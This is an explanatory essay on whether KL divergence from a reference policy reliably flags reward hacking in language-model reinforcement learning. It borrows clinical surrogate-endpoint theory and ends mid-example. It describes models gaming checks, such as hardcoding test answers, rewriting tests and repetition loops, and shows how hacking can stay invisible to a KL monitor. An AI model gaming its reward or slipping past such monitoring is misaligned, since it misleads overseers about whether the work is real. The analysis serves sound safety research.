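# Is KL divergence from the reference policy a valid proxy for reward hacking?

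## What KL divergence measures and what counts as reward hacking

Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how much one probability distribution differs from another. Engineers who train large language models by reinforcement learning use it to track how far a model has moved from the version they started with. Many also treat a sudden jump or a very large value as a warning that the model may have found a way to score well without doing its task, which is called reward hacking. KL takes little compute to measure, while counting hacks takes a lot of work, so engineers use KL as a proxy for hacking, though whether it is a good one is still an open question.

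### How reinforcement learning changes a model

A language model responds to a prompt one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. It assigns a probability to every possible response and generates text by sampling from that distribution, which is called the policy in reinforcement learning. Each round of training samples several responses to a prompt, scores them, and adjusts the model to make high-scoring responses more probable. For comparison, engineers often keep a fixed copy of a model, usually the one training started from, as the reference policy.

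The score is the proxy reward. It stands in for the true reward, which is what the designers want (working code, true answers, useful advice) but training does not measure. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, people compare pairs of responses, engineers fit a reward model to predict those preferences, and the policy trains on the predictions. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, or RLVR, the score comes from an automatic check. Real training recipes mix the two. *Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on an open model family from the Allen Institute for AI, describes a maths checker that compares the final answer with a stored one and returns 1 or 0, and a code checker that runs test cases. For open-ended chat, where no such check exists, another language model scores the response between 0 and 1.

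### Hacks, hack rate and lost reward

Suppose the prompt asks for a function that returns the n-th prime number, and the tests try n = 1, 5 and 10, expecting 2, 11 and 29. A response could contain a lookup table with those three answers and return 0 for everything else. It passes every test and cannot find a single other prime. That response is a hack: it earns proxy reward by exploiting an error in the proxy. (A coding agent with access to the test files has a blunter option, which is to rewrite the tests.)

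Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, a survey of the field, define reward hacking as a shift of probability towards outputs that maximise the proxy reward while degrading the true one. They also cite a stricter formal definition, under which hacking occurs only if the *expected* true reward goes down. The difference sounds pedantic, but it changes what one should count. Here is an invented example, with the prime-number prompt and only three possible responses:

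| | Reference policy | Shortcut policy | Solving policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solves the task | 10% | 10% | 40% |
| Fails the tests | 80% | 50% | 50% |
| Passes with a lookup table | 10% | 40% | 10% |
| Proxy reward (fraction passing) | 20% | 50% | 50% |
| Hack rate | 10% | 40% | 10% |
| Hack share | 50% | 80% | 20% |

The hack rate is the fraction of all responses that are hacks, and the hack share is the fraction of *accepted* responses that are hacks. In the solving policy, the hack rate has not changed, but the hack share has dropped from 50% to 20% because more correct solutions are now accepted. Anyone who inspects only responses that passed the tests is estimating the hack share.

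Loss of true reward is a separate endpoint. The shortcut policy hacks four times as often as the reference policy but solves the task at the same 10% rate, so its behavior doesn't count as reward hacking under the strict definition. Conversely, if a reward model gives higher scores to long-winded and flattering responses, a chat model may steadily become more of both and worse on average, even though an inspector wouldn't confidently label any single response a hack.

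### The formula, worked by hand

Write P for the trained policy and Q for the reference policy. For one prompt,

KL(P ‖ Q) = Σ P(y) · ln [ P(y) / Q(y) ],

where the sum runs over all possible responses y. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. For the shortcut policy, the correct solution contributes 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.1) = 0, the failing response 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.8) = −0.235, and the lookup table 0.4 × ln(0.4/0.1) = 0.555. The total is 0.32 nats.

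The total for the solving policy is also 0.32 nats, because the sum has the same three terms, with those for the correct solution and the lookup table swapped. KL measures how far a policy has moved from the reference, and its formula doesn't include reward or correctness. The two policies also have the same proxy reward, so the reward curve wouldn't distinguish them either. I chose the numbers to make the example symmetric, and the two kinds of policy might well be easier to tell apart in real runs.

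The symmetry is artificial, of course, and real runs might be kinder.

### Estimates, units, direction and reference

The exact KL divergence for whole responses can't be computed in practice because it requires a sum over every possible text (Shah, Obando-Ceron and Jain, 2025, *A Comedy of Estimators*). Training programs estimate it from samples. In the method described in Lambert's (2026) textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, the program draws a response from the trained policy, adds up the log-probabilities each model gives to its tokens, and subtracts the reference policy's total from the trained policy's. The average difference over many responses estimates KL, but single samples are noisy and can be negative. In the example, a sampled lookup table gives +1.39 and a sampled failure gives −0.47.

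A common alternative uses r − ln r − 1 for each sample, where r is the reference probability divided by the policy probability. *Reinforcement Learning for Scalable and Trustworthy Intelligent Systems* (2026) describes this estimator as positive, unbiased and low in variance. The estimator gives 0.64 for the lookup table, 0.13 for the failure and 0 for the correct solution, and the weighted average is again 0.32. However, an accurate KL estimate can still make a weak penalty. Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, a field guide to failed training runs, warns that the same estimator gives a biased *gradient* when engineers put it in the training loss, so the penalty barely restrains the policy.

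KL figures are easy to misread because some dashboards show the sum over a response's tokens while others show the average per token. An average of 0.001 nats per token adds up to 0.1 nats over a 100-token answer, but to about 14.6 nats over 14,628 tokens, the mean response length that *Olmo 3* reports. A policy that writes longer responses at the same per-token KL will have a higher per-response KL. The dashboard number is also an average over prompts, which can hide a change limited to a few prompts. A shift of 5 nats on 1% of prompts adds only 0.05 nats to the mean.

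KL is also asymmetric. The form above, which averages over the trained policy's responses, is the reverse KL, the usual choice in this kind of training. Suppose the reference policy produces a hack once in a million responses and the trained policy produces it in 10% of them, with the probabilities of all other responses scaled down evenly. The reverse KL is about 1.06 nats. The forward KL, which averages over the reference policy's responses, is only about 0.11 nats, because the reference policy almost never samples the hack. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, whose experiments Lambert summarises, found that forward KL tracks how much a model forgets of its earlier skills, with an R² of 0.96, but that result does not carry over to hacks.

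KL divergence also depends on which policy serves as the reference. This is most often the instruction-tuned model at the start of training, but Lambert notes that it can be an earlier reinforcement learning checkpoint. *Target Policy Optimization* (2026), whose controlled experiments train from scratch, penalizes divergence from the snapshot that generated the latest batch. KL to a recent snapshot measures the size of a step, so it can stay small even as many steps take the policy far from where it started. Verma cautions against refreshing the reference every hundred steps or so unless the algorithm is designed for it, because refreshing changes what KL means and weakens the anchor to the original model.

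### Why engineers watch it

The case for watching KL rests on how people build proxies. A reward model learns from comparisons between responses, typically from the reference policy or similar models, so its scores are most reliable on that kind of text. Wang and colleagues describe how a high proxy reward goes with real quality early in training, but strong optimisation then pushes the policy towards outputs that the evaluator's training data hardly covered, where superficial features dominate the score. If the policy has to move far from the reference policy to reach the proxy's errors, it makes sense to measure that distance. Reverse KL is a sensible direction to use because it rises most when the policy favours text that the reference policy would hardly ever write.

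The argument is looser for automatic checks. *Olmo 3* ran its synthetic code tests against model-written solutions, kept the problems where the solution passed more than 80% of the tests, and removed the tests it failed. This is decent evidence that the tests accept ordinary attempts, but very little about how they treat programs that nobody would write except to pass tests.

The argument also holds only if the reference policy rarely hacks. In the prime-number example, the lookup table already had a 10% probability, and a KL divergence of a third of a nat was enough to raise that to 40%. Even if every hack required a large divergence, a large divergence would not imply a hack, because learning the task also moves the policy away from the reference.

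### What practitioners do in 2026

Verma's guide lists KL to the reference among five dashboard signals that tend to move 30 to 100 steps before the reward curve visibly breaks. It describes a sudden spike in KL as "often the signature of reward hacking" or of instability. Verma suggests a ceiling of around 0.5 as a starting point, to adjust for each run. The dashboard chapter does not give a unit for that ceiling, which matters because 0.5 nats per response is a modest shift, while 0.5 nats per token would exceed 7,000 nats over a response as long as those in *Olmo 3*.

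Two of the guide's failure patterns closely match reward hacking. In repetition hacking, the reward holds steady or climbs and KL rises while the text degenerates into loops and an independent judge's score falls. In reference drift, reward and KL both climb while a held-out evaluation gets worse. But KL also spikes in entropy collapse, where the policy narrows to near-identical responses. In one of Verma's own runs, a 14-billion-parameter model on software repair tasks, entropy (a measure of the variety in the policy's output) fell from 0.42 to 0.03 in 30 steps and KL spiked. Verma attributed this to the optimiser's clipping rule, not to reward hacking. The guide's stopping rule is therefore more cautious than the one-line advice about spikes. It recommends stopping a run only when KL spikes and a held-out evaluation falls, so it relies heavily on the evaluation.

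Many teams also use KL to keep the policy close to the reference policy, by subtracting a multiple of it, beta, from the reward. Lambert calls this the most popular form of regularisation in RLHF as of 2026. *ReviewGuard* (2026), a system for AI-assisted peer review, includes such a penalty with a coefficient of 0.1 and the stated aim of preventing over-optimisation.

Reasoning models, by contrast, have been trained without the KL term. *Olmo 3* drops it, citing GLM-4.5, a large open-weight Chinese model, and *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) among its precedents. It reports that removing the term lets the policy update more freely and "does not lead to over-optimization or destabilized training". This claim appears in a list of algorithm changes without a count of hacks, so it is best read as a practitioner's observation. *MiMo* (2025), the report on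 Xiaomi's reasoning model, likewise describes removing the term without loss of stability. Lambert attributes the change to longer reasoning runs and rewards that became less prone to over-optimisation. If so, these teams were relying on their reward checkers, and their success is only weak evidence about whether KL is a valid proxy for reward hacking.

Teams also keep or drop the KL penalty for reasons unrelated to hacking. *Aryabhata 2* (2026) trained without a KL term because the policy and a reference model would not both fit in the memory of two GPUs. The *Target Policy Optimization* experiments kept a penalty in their baseline because training collapsed without it when rewards were sparse. A team that drops the penalty can still compute KL later if it saves the starting checkpoint. However, a healthy run without the penalty may move much further from the reference policy, so a KL ceiling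 tuned on penalised runs may no longer be suitable.

### Four uses of one number

"Does KL work?" is really four questions, because people put the number to four uses.

To work as an alarm, KL has to change within a single run when hacking begins, early enough to be useful and without too many false alerts. This is the least demanding use of KL because the unit, the estimator and the reference policy can stay the same throughout the run. An alarm that is wrong half the time can still be worth having if it only prompts someone to look at some samples.

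KL is harder to use for comparing runs than for monitoring a single run. Choosing the run with the lower KL is justified only if runs with lower KL also hack less, even though the runs may differ in response length, prompts or starting model. A spike in KL can be informative within each run even when KL levels are useless for ranking the runs.

A certificate is the claim that a run with low KL contains no hacking worth worrying about. False alerts don't count against this claim, but a miss like the shortcut policy, with its 40% hack rate at 0.32 nats, would disprove it.

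Using KL as a penalty differs from using it to detect hacking, because training then acts on KL directly. A penalty should be judged by whether it reduces hacking and how much legitimate learning it prevents. A correlation between KL and hacking in unpenalised runs is not enough to establish either, because a penalised policy may give up improvements that require a large KL and keep a hack that requires little. KL can also be a poor detector of hacking but a useful penalty, since penalising it can limit all changes to the policy, including hacks, without distinguishing between them.

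## How medicine tests whether a surrogate endpoint is valid

The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) tested whether drugs that suppress irregular heartbeats save the lives of heart attack survivors. Survivors with frequent extra beats from the ventricles are more likely to die suddenly, so suppressing those beats seemed a sensible way to prevent deaths. The US Food and Drug Administration had already approved two of the drugs, encainide and flecainide, based on their effect on heart rhythm.

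According to *Preliminary report* (1989), the trial's first publication, the investigators began by giving each patient the drugs and using a portable heart monitor to check whether the extra beats were suppressed. They were in 75% of the first 2,309 patients. For the main comparison, the investigators randomly assigned only those patients to an active drug or a placebo. The final totals below come from Journal Watch (1991).

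| | Encainide or flecainide | Placebo |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths, preliminary report | 56 of 730 (7.7%) | 22 of 725 (3.0%) |
| Arrhythmic deaths and cardiac arrests, preliminary report | 33 of 730 (4.5%) | 9 of 725 (1.2%) |
| Deaths, final report | 63 of 755 (8.3%) | 26 of 743 (3.5%) |

The investigators stopped this part of the trial early. In the preliminary report, the relative risk was 2.5 for death from any cause and 3.6 for arrhythmic death or cardiac arrest. Later papers often report a threefold rise in overall mortality, which confuses the two figures. Tracking milder events would not have revealed the danger, because fainting, angina, heart failure and repeat heart attacks were about equally common in both groups. The third drug, moricizine, went into a second trial. *The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* reports that this trial also ended early, after an excess of cardiac deaths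 in the first two weeks of treatment.

Extra heartbeats were a surrogate endpoint here, a quantity that researchers measure in place of the outcome they care about, called the true endpoint. Surrogates are common because they save time and money. *Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial reports (CONSORT-Surrogate)* (Manyara, Davies and colleagues, 2024) cites estimates that between 20% and 78% of trials use one as their primary outcome, depending on the disease and the definition. An engineer who measures KL instead of counting hacks is also using a surrogate to save time and money, and statisticians have studied since the 1980s when a surrogate can safely replace the true endpoint.

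### Prentice's definition and the four conditions

Prentice (1989), in *Surrogate Endpoints in Clinical Trials*, proposed a strict definition. A variable is a surrogate for the true endpoint if a test of whether the treatments differ in their effect on the surrogate is also a valid test of whether they differ in their effect on the true endpoint. Write Z for the treatment, S for the surrogate, T for the true endpoint, and f(T | Z) for the distribution of T among people who received treatment Z. The definition is then

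f(S | Z) = f(S) if and only if f(T | Z) = f(T).

Checking this directly would take a large number of trials that measured both endpoints. Statisticians therefore work with four conditions that a single trial can address:

1. f(S | Z) ≠ f(S). The treatment changes the surrogate.
2. f(T | Z) ≠ f(T). The treatment changes the true endpoint.
3. f(T | S) ≠ f(T). The surrogate carries information about the true endpoint.
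4. f(T | S, Z) = f(T | S). For anyone who knows the surrogate, the treatment carries no further information about the true endpoint.

Prentice proposed the third and fourth criteria. Later writers added the first two because a trial provides little evidence about whether changes in the surrogate track changes in the true endpoint if the treatment changes neither.

The fourth condition requires that a treated and an untreated patient with the same surrogate value face the same risk. Prentice shows how demanding this is with breast cancer screening, where researchers hoped to use diagnoses of advanced cancer as a surrogate for deaths. Screening may change how many women receive such a diagnosis, but it must not change the risk of death among women who have one, or among women who don't. The definition of "advanced" therefore has to be broad enough that the cancers it leaves out are almost harmless,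 yet narrow enough that earlier screening no longer makes any difference for the cancers it includes. A definition that meets one of these requirements may well fail the other.

A short calculation shows why the condition matters. The distribution of the true endpoint under a treatment is an average over surrogate values:

f(T | Z) = Σ f(T | s, Z) · f(s | Z), summing over all values s.

Under condition 4, the first factor becomes f(T | s), which doesn't involve the treatment. The treatment can then affect T only by changing how often each surrogate value occurs, so a treatment that has no effect on S has no effect on T.

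A treatment can change a surrogate without changing the true outcome, even when each value of the surrogate carries the same risk in both treatment groups. *Criteria for the Validation of Surrogate Endpoints in Randomized Experiments* (Buyse and Molenberghs, 1998) gives an example in which the surrogate has three values, with risks of 20%, 50% and 80%. In one group of 500 patients, 50 have the lowest value, 300 the middle one and 150 the highest. In the other group, the numbers are 150, 100 and 250. Each group has 280 bad outcomes, because the second group's extra patients at the low end offset its extra patients at the high end. This can't happen with a yes-or-no surrogate that meets conditions 3 and 4, but it could happen with KL, which takes a continuous range of values.

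Under Prentice's definition, a surrogate is also valid only for comparing particular treatments. Blood pressure might work for comparing drugs that lower blood pressure but be useless for comparing drugs that lower cholesterol. The population matters too. *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease*, a reappraisal of CAST, argues that doctors have extended CAST's result from people with a recent heart attack to other heart conditions that the trial never studied. Likewise, the claim that KL is a valid surrogate for hacking is incomplete until it names the training changes being compared.

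### The surrogate paradox

In CAST the surrogate improved and the true endpoint got worse, even though a better surrogate value predicts a better outcome in untreated patients. Statisticians call this the surrogate paradox. The invented numbers below show how it can arise.

| | Placebo | Drug |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with frequent extra beats | 80% | 30% |
| Death rate among patients with frequent extra beats | 4% | 16% |
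| Death rate among other patients | 0.5% | 5% |
| Overall death rate | 3.3% | 8.3% |

Patients with frequent extra beats die more often than patients without them in the placebo group, in the drug group, and in the two groups combined (7.3% against 4.0%, if the groups are the same size). The drug cuts the share of patients with frequent extra beats from 80% to 30%, but it more than doubles the overall death rate because it raises the risk for both kinds of patient. The first three conditions hold and the fourth fails.

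A correlation can't rule this out because it describes how patients differ from one another, while the drug harms them through a mechanism that doesn't involve the surrogate. Likewise, in the real trial, if condition 4 had held and fewer extra beats meant a lower risk, patients on the drugs would have died less often than those on placebo. The investigators never established what the other mechanism was.

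Weir and Taylor (2022), in *Informed decision‐making*, list several ways a surrogate can mislead. It may accompany the disease process without causing the outcome. It may lie on only one of several causal pathways, so that changing it does little. Or the treatment may have effects outside the disease process. Prentice points to the Multiple Risk Factor Intervention Trial, where there were important differences in blood pressure, smoking and cholesterol between the two groups, but not the expected difference in deaths from heart disease. AIDS researchers found that falling counts of CD4 cells, a type of immune cell, predicted death, but Buyse and Molenberghs describe the counts as a poor surrogate for survival in drug trials.

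Some treatments have also helped patients without measurably changing the surrogate. A certificate based on KL could fail in a similar but harmful way, with the hack rate rising while KL hardly changes.

### Measuring how much of the effect a surrogate captures

Condition 4 is hard to test because it requires an effect to be absent. Buyse and Molenberghs's main example is a trial of interferon-alfa in 190 people losing their sight to macular degeneration. They asked whether losing two lines on an eye chart by six months could stand in for losing three lines by one year. Interferon roughly doubled the odds of sight loss on both measures. Adjusting for the six-month result reduced the odds ratio between treatment and one-year loss from 1.93 to 1.44, which was no longer statistically significant (P = 0.34). This only weakly supports condition 4, because a trial this small could easily miss a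 real remaining effect.

In 1992 Freedman, Graubard and Schatzkin proposed estimating the proportion of the treatment effect that the surrogate explains:

PE = 1 − β_S / β.

β is the treatment's effect on the true endpoint, and β_S is the same effect after adjustment for the surrogate. PE is 1 if adjustment removes the whole effect, making β_S 0, and PE is 0 if adjustment changes nothing. Freedman and colleagues would accept a surrogate if the lower confidence limit of PE exceeded a threshold such as 0.5 or 0.75.

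Despite its name, PE isn't a true proportion, because β_S can fall outside the range between 0 and β. *The validation of surrogate endpoints in meta-analyses of randomized experiments* (Buyse, Molenberghs and colleagues, 2000) used trials of two chemotherapy combinations for ovarian cancer to examine whether the time until the disease progresses can stand in for survival. In the two larger trials, β was 0.149 and β_S was −0.051. Adjusting for the surrogate reversed the direction of the effect and gave a PE of 1.34, which would mean that the surrogate explained 134% of the effect. If adjustment makes the effect larger, PE is negative.

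PE is also hard to estimate because its denominator, the treatment effect on the true endpoint (β), is uncertain. In the eye trial, PE was 0.45, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.30 to 4.35. Freedman and colleagues advised that β should exceed four standard errors, but a researcher with such strong evidence on the true endpoint would have little need for a surrogate.

Buyse and Molenberghs therefore use two separate measures. The relative effect, RE = β/α, is the treatment's effect on the true endpoint, β, divided by its effect on the surrogate, α, so multiplying the effect on the surrogate by RE gives the effect on the true endpoint. The adjusted association measures how closely the surrogate and the true endpoint are related among patients on the same treatment. For normally distributed endpoints in standardised units, this is a correlation, ρ, and PE equals ρ/RE. The formula explains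 the odd values, since PE exceeds 1 whenever RE is positive but smaller than ρ, and this is not evidence against the surrogate.

The split also shows that a single trial can establish more about the adjusted association than about the relative effect. In the eye trial, the adjusted association was strong and fairly well determined, with an odds ratio of 18.5 and a confidence interval from 8.9 to 38.8. The relative effect was 0.94, but its interval ran from 0.20 to 3.15. The trial had 190 patients for estimating the association, but only one treatment comparison for estimating how an effect on S converts into an effect on T.

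### Evidence from many trials

The remedy is to collect many comparisons. In the meta-analytic method of Buyse and colleagues, patient j in trial i has a surrogate value and a true endpoint given by

S_ij = μ_Si + α_i Z_ij + ε_Sij
T_ij = μ_Ti + β_i Z_ij + ε_Tij.

The μ terms are each trial's baselines, α_i and β_i are the treatment's effects in that trial, and the ε terms are what remains for each patient. The method then produces two numbers between 0 and 1:

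- R²_indiv is the squared correlation between the two ε terms. It measures how well the surrogate predicts the true endpoint for an individual patient, after allowing for the treatment and the trial.
- R²_trial measures how well the treatment's effect on the surrogate predicts its effect on the true endpoint from trial to trial. In the simpler version, it is the squared correlation between α_i and β_i.

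Buyse and colleagues had only four ovarian cancer trials, so they treated the hospitals in the two larger trials as separate units, for 50 units in all. R²_trial was about 0.94 and R²_indiv about 0.89, and they accepted time to progression as a surrogate for survival. The practical gain was modest, because most patients died within a year of progression. For the eye disease, R²_trial was 0.69 and R²_indiv was 0.48 across 36 centres. They rejected the six-month measurement, although it was the same kind of test on the same eyes only six months earlier.

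Alonso, Molenberghs and colleagues (2004) stress in *Prentice's Approach and the Meta-Analytic Paradigm* that individual-level surrogacy implies nothing about the trial level, and that a surrogate can predict treatment effects well even if it predicts individual patients' outcomes poorly. Which level matters depends on the purpose. A doctor giving a patient a prognosis needs individual-level surrogacy, while a regulator judging a new drug needs trial-level surrogacy.

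Weir and Taylor report the cutoffs that Germany's Institute for Quality and Efficiency in Health Care uses to judge whether R²_trial is high enough. The institute treats a surrogate as highly reliable if the lower confidence limit of the correlation is at least 0.85 (an R² of 0.72), and as invalid if that limit is 0.7 or below in a reliable study. In *The Meta-analytic Framework for the Evaluation of Surrogate Endpoints in Clinical Trials* (2008), Molenberghs, Burzykowski and colleagues prefer to leave room for clinical judgement rather than set a fixed cutoff.

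An R² is also hard to turn into a decision about a particular drug. Burzykowski and Buyse (2006), in *Surrogate threshold effect*, offered a more practical number: the smallest effect on the surrogate that lets researchers predict a non-zero effect on the true endpoint. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each unit of effect on S has gone with half a unit of effect on T in past trials, and that the 95% prediction interval extends one unit either side. A new drug that moves S by 1 unit has a predicted effect on T of 0.5, with an interval from −0.5 to 1.5, so it might do nothing or cause harm. Only at 2 units does the lower end of the interval reach zero, so the surrogate threshold effect is 2. If no drug has ever moved the surrogate that far, the surrogate has little practical use. (Real prediction intervals change width with the size of the effect, which complicates the arithmetic but not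 the idea.)

The threshold depends on both how well the effects correlate and how much data supports the prediction. A surrogate with an R²_trial near 1 can still have a threshold too large to be useful if the estimates come from a few small trials.

### Criticisms of Prentice's criteria

The most common complaint is that the criteria are too strict and can't be verified. A researcher can reject condition 4 but never prove it, since a trial may miss a remaining treatment effect only because it was too small. If condition 2 is read as requiring statistical significance, researchers need clear evidence on the true endpoint, which removes much of the need for a surrogate. For example, in the two larger ovarian cancer trials, the effect on survival had a P value of 0.079, so time to progression failed condition 2, although the many-centre analysis strongly supported it as a surrogate.

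The four conditions are equivalent to Prentice's definition only when both endpoints are binary. For normally distributed endpoints in a single trial, Alonso and colleagues show that the definition holds only if S and T are perfectly correlated within treatment groups, which no realistic surrogate achieves.

Prentice anticipated much of this. Prentice ended the 1989 paper "somewhat pessimistic" about the concept of surrogate endpoints, and explained in 2000 that the framework was meant to show how rarely an early surrogate gives direct information about a later outcome. On that reading, the criteria's strictness is not a defect, and they are most useful for identifying problems with a proposed surrogate.

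The many-trial method relaxes the criteria, but even a surrogate with an excellent record may fail for a new drug that works differently from the earlier ones. Buyse and colleagues call the assumption that it won't fail a "leap of faith" that rests mainly on biology.

Alonso and colleagues reply to the general criticism by arguing that statistical evidence is only one component of a decision that also depends on clinical and biological knowledge. Molenberghs and colleagues note that international guidelines for clinical trials similarly call for a plausible biological link, evidence that the surrogate predicts the outcome in populations, and trials in which effects on the surrogate matched effects on the outcome. Weir and Taylor describe a hierarchy of evidence with biological plausibility alone at the bottom, observed correlation in the middle, and agreement between treatment effects across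 randomised trials at the top.

The reply is reasonable, but people can also use "wider judgement" to excuse a lack of evidence. Weir and Taylor cite a review of 194 US cancer-drug authorisations that relied on surrogates. The reviewers found no documented correlation between the surrogate and mortality for 61% of them, and a consistently high correlation for only 5%.

Most of the evidence for KL so far is at the lower levels of that hierarchy. The proposed mechanism is plausible because a reward model is less reliable on unfamiliar text, and practitioners such as Verma report that KL often spikes when runs go wrong. Researchers had both kinds of evidence for extra heartbeats before CAST began.

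### From clinical trials to training runs

The medical terms carry over to reinforcement learning as follows.

| Clinical trial | Model training |
|---|---|
| Treatment (Z) | A training change, such as removing the KL penalty or rewriting the tests |
| Surrogate endpoint (S) | KL, the proxy reward or a judge's preference |
| True endpoint (T) | The hack rate that an audit finds |
| Patient | A run, or a checkpoint or prompt within it |
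| Trial | A comparison of runs with and without the change |

An audit here means checking a sample of responses by a method independent of the proxy reward. If the audit misses the same problems as the reward, T becomes another surrogate. The "patient" is usually a whole run or checkpoint, because KL describes a distribution over responses rather than a single response.

Unit-level surrogacy means that KL predicts the hack rate among units trained with the same recipe. Trial-level surrogacy means that, across many training changes, each change's effect on KL predicts its effect on the hack rate. An engineer who uses KL to choose between recipes needs trial-level surrogacy. Using KL as an alarm within one run requires only weak unit-level surrogacy. A KL penalty acts directly on the surrogate, as encainide did.

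Suppose an engineer compares two recipes that differ only in their test suites. Both reach a KL of 10 nats, but the audited hack rate is 2% under recipe A and 30% under recipe B. All the numbers in this example are invented, including those for the earlier checkpoints in the table.

| KL from the reference policy | Hack rate, recipe A | Hack rate, recipe B |
|---|---|---|
| 2 nats | 0.4% | 6% |
| 5 nats | 1% | 15% |
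| 10 nats | 2% | 30% |

At the final checkpoints, condition 2 holds because the change of tests affects the hack rate, but condition 1 fails because the change has no effect on KL. Failing condition 1 would be excusable if the hack rate had not changed either, but it did. Condition 4 also fails, and this is the failure that matters. Among responses from policies at 10 nats, the probability of a hack is 0.02 under recipe A and 0.30 under recipe B, so knowing the recipe still helps a great deal in predicting hacks when the KL is already known. KL also fails on the later measures. The effect on the hack rate is 28 percentage points both before and after adjustment for KL, so the proportion explained is 0. The relative effect is undefined because it would be 28 divided by 0.

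Within each run, shown as a column in the table, the hack rate is exactly proportional to KL. An engineer who saw only one run might conclude that KL was an excellent surrogate, and it might work as an alarm in recipe B. But recipe B's hack rate at 2 nats is three times recipe A's at 10 nats, so choosing the checkpoint with the lower KL would be a mistake. The correlation within a run is also weaker evidence than it looks, because KL and hacking both rise as training goes on, and the number of training steps would correlate with hacking too.

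In some respects engineers are better placed than doctors to run these tests. An audit of 500 responses from each final policy would find about 10 hacks under recipe A and 150 under recipe B. That difference is around 13 standard errors, well above the four that Freedman and colleagues asked for. (It establishes a difference between two trained policies. To attribute it to the recipes, the engineer would have to repeat the runs with different random seeds.)

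Weir and Taylor describe a definition by Frangakis and Rubin, under which a treatment should make no difference to T among patients whose surrogate would have the same value with or without the treatment. A doctor can never observe both outcomes for one patient, but an engineer can come closer by copying a checkpoint and continuing to train it under each recipe.

The analogy is also weaker because training optimizes a policy for reward, including by exploiting the reward's errors, whereas a patient's body is not optimized to improve a biomarker. Drug companies do select compounds that move a biomarker, but this selection is slower, and a compound stays the same once the trial begins. In training, optimization continues throughout the run, so a relationship between S and T that held in the first thousand steps may not hold in the next thousand.

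This affects the proxy reward most, because training optimises it directly. KL is less affected in runs without a penalty, where the objective does not include it. With a penalty, training optimises KL too. Suppose a hack and an honest improvement would each add 0.5 to the reward, but the hack adds 2 nats of KL and the honest improvement adds 6. With a beta of 0.1, the net gain after the penalty is 0.3 for the hack and −0.1 for the honest improvement, so training would favour the hack. An engineer who had found that low KL went with little hacking in unpenalised runs could see the opposite pattern after adding the penalty.

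## How much hacking a given KL value allows

If a hack is rare under the reference policy, any policy that commits it often must have some minimum KL divergence from the reference. This minimum, which can be derived in a few lines of algebra, is the only firm guarantee that KL gives against hacking. How useful it is depends on how rare the hack was before training and how much reward it earns.

### The least KL that a hack requires

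Sort all possible responses to a prompt into hacks and everything else. Let q be the probability that the reference policy produces a hack, and p the probability that the trained policy does. Each policy's probability for a particular hack is its total (p or q) times that response's share of the total. The hacks therefore contribute p ln(p/q) to KL, plus p times the divergence between the two sets of shares, which can't be negative. The other responses split in the same way. Dropping both leftover parts gives

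KL(P ‖ Q) ≥ p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q)).

This bound is a case of the data-processing inequality, which *Multi-Reward Hacking* (Li, Woo and colleagues, 2026) also applies to hacks. KL equals the bound when training multiplies the probability of every hack by one factor and the probability of every other response by another. In the prime-number example, the shortcut policy raised the share of lookup tables from 10% to 40%. That change requires a KL of at least 0.31 nats, and the actual KL was 0.32.

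The table gives the smallest possible KL, in nats per response, for several changes in the hack rate.

| Hack rate under the reference policy | Trained policy hacks 10% of the time | 50% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0 | 0.51 | 2.3 |
| 1% | 0.14 | 1.6 | 4.6 |
| 0.1% | 0.37 | 2.8 | 6.9 |
| One in a million | 1.1 | 6.2 | 13.8 |

The last column is ln(1/q), so if a hack is a thousand times rarer under the reference policy, the KL of a policy that always commits it is only 6.9 nats higher. These KL values are small for long responses. At 0.001 nats per token, the KL over a typical *Olmo 3* response is 14.6 nats, which is enough for a policy to always commit a hack that the reference policy commits about once in two million responses.

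The bound also gives the maximum hack rate at a known KL. At 0.5 nats per response, the hack rate could be as high as 22% if the reference policy hacks 1% of the time, 13% if it hacks 0.1% of the time, and 5% if it hacks once in a million responses. To guarantee that a hack with a one-in-a-million reference rate stays below 1%, KL would have to stay under about 0.08 nats.

This kind of certificate requires a value for q, the rate at which the reference policy commits the hack, and an engineer can't look that up for a hack they haven't thought of. By Pinsker's inequality, which doesn't require q, the hack rate can exceed the reference policy's by at most √(KL/2). That is 10 percentage points at 0.02 nats and 50 points at 0.5 nats. At 2 nats the limit is 100 points, so the bound no longer rules out any hack rate.

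The derivation applies to any group of responses, not only hacks. If the reference policy opens one response in a thousand with a bold heading and the trained policy opens half of them that way, the minimum KL is again 2.8 nats. If a policy always adopts three harmless habits, each of which the reference policy showed independently in 1% of responses, KL is at least 13.8 nats, the same minimum as for a policy that always commits a one-in-a-million hack. Learning to solve a problem every time, when the reference policy solved it 1% of the time, takes at least 4.6 nats. KL therefore limits how common a rare hack can become, but a given value is equally consistent with a hack, a new format or a new skill. A KL penalty doesn't distinguish between them either, and with a pass-or-fail reward it leaves the share of hacks among passing responses the same as in the reference policy.

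### Rare responses with enormous rewards

The bound limits how often a policy hacks, but not how much proxy reward each hack receives. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) study what happens when a few responses receive enormous proxy reward. They write the proxy reward as U = V + X, where V is the true reward and X is the proxy's error.

How much hacking a given KL value allows depends on the tail of the proxy reward's distribution under the reference policy, meaning how quickly high rewards become rare. A distribution is heavy-tailed if its tail shrinks more slowly than any exponential, so that e^(ax) · Pr(X > x) grows without limit for every positive a. Wealth and financial returns are examples. Kwa and colleagues prove that if the proxy reward is heavy-tailed under the reference policy, then for any M and any ε > 0, there is a policy with an average proxy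 reward above M and a KL divergence below ε.

The proof picks a high threshold t and raises the probability of a reward above t to c/t, for some constant c. Since each of these responses earns more than t, they add roughly c or more to the average. The KL is at most about

(c/t) · ln(1/Pr(reward > t)),

where the probability is the reference policy's. For an exponential tail, the logarithm is proportional to t, so the two factors cancel and KL doesn't fall as t rises. For a heavy tail, the logarithm grows more slowly than t, so KL shrinks towards zero. The following invented example uses c = 10 and compares a power-law tail, Pr(reward > t) = 1/t³, with an exponential one, e^(−t). Every row raises the average proxy reward by at least 10.

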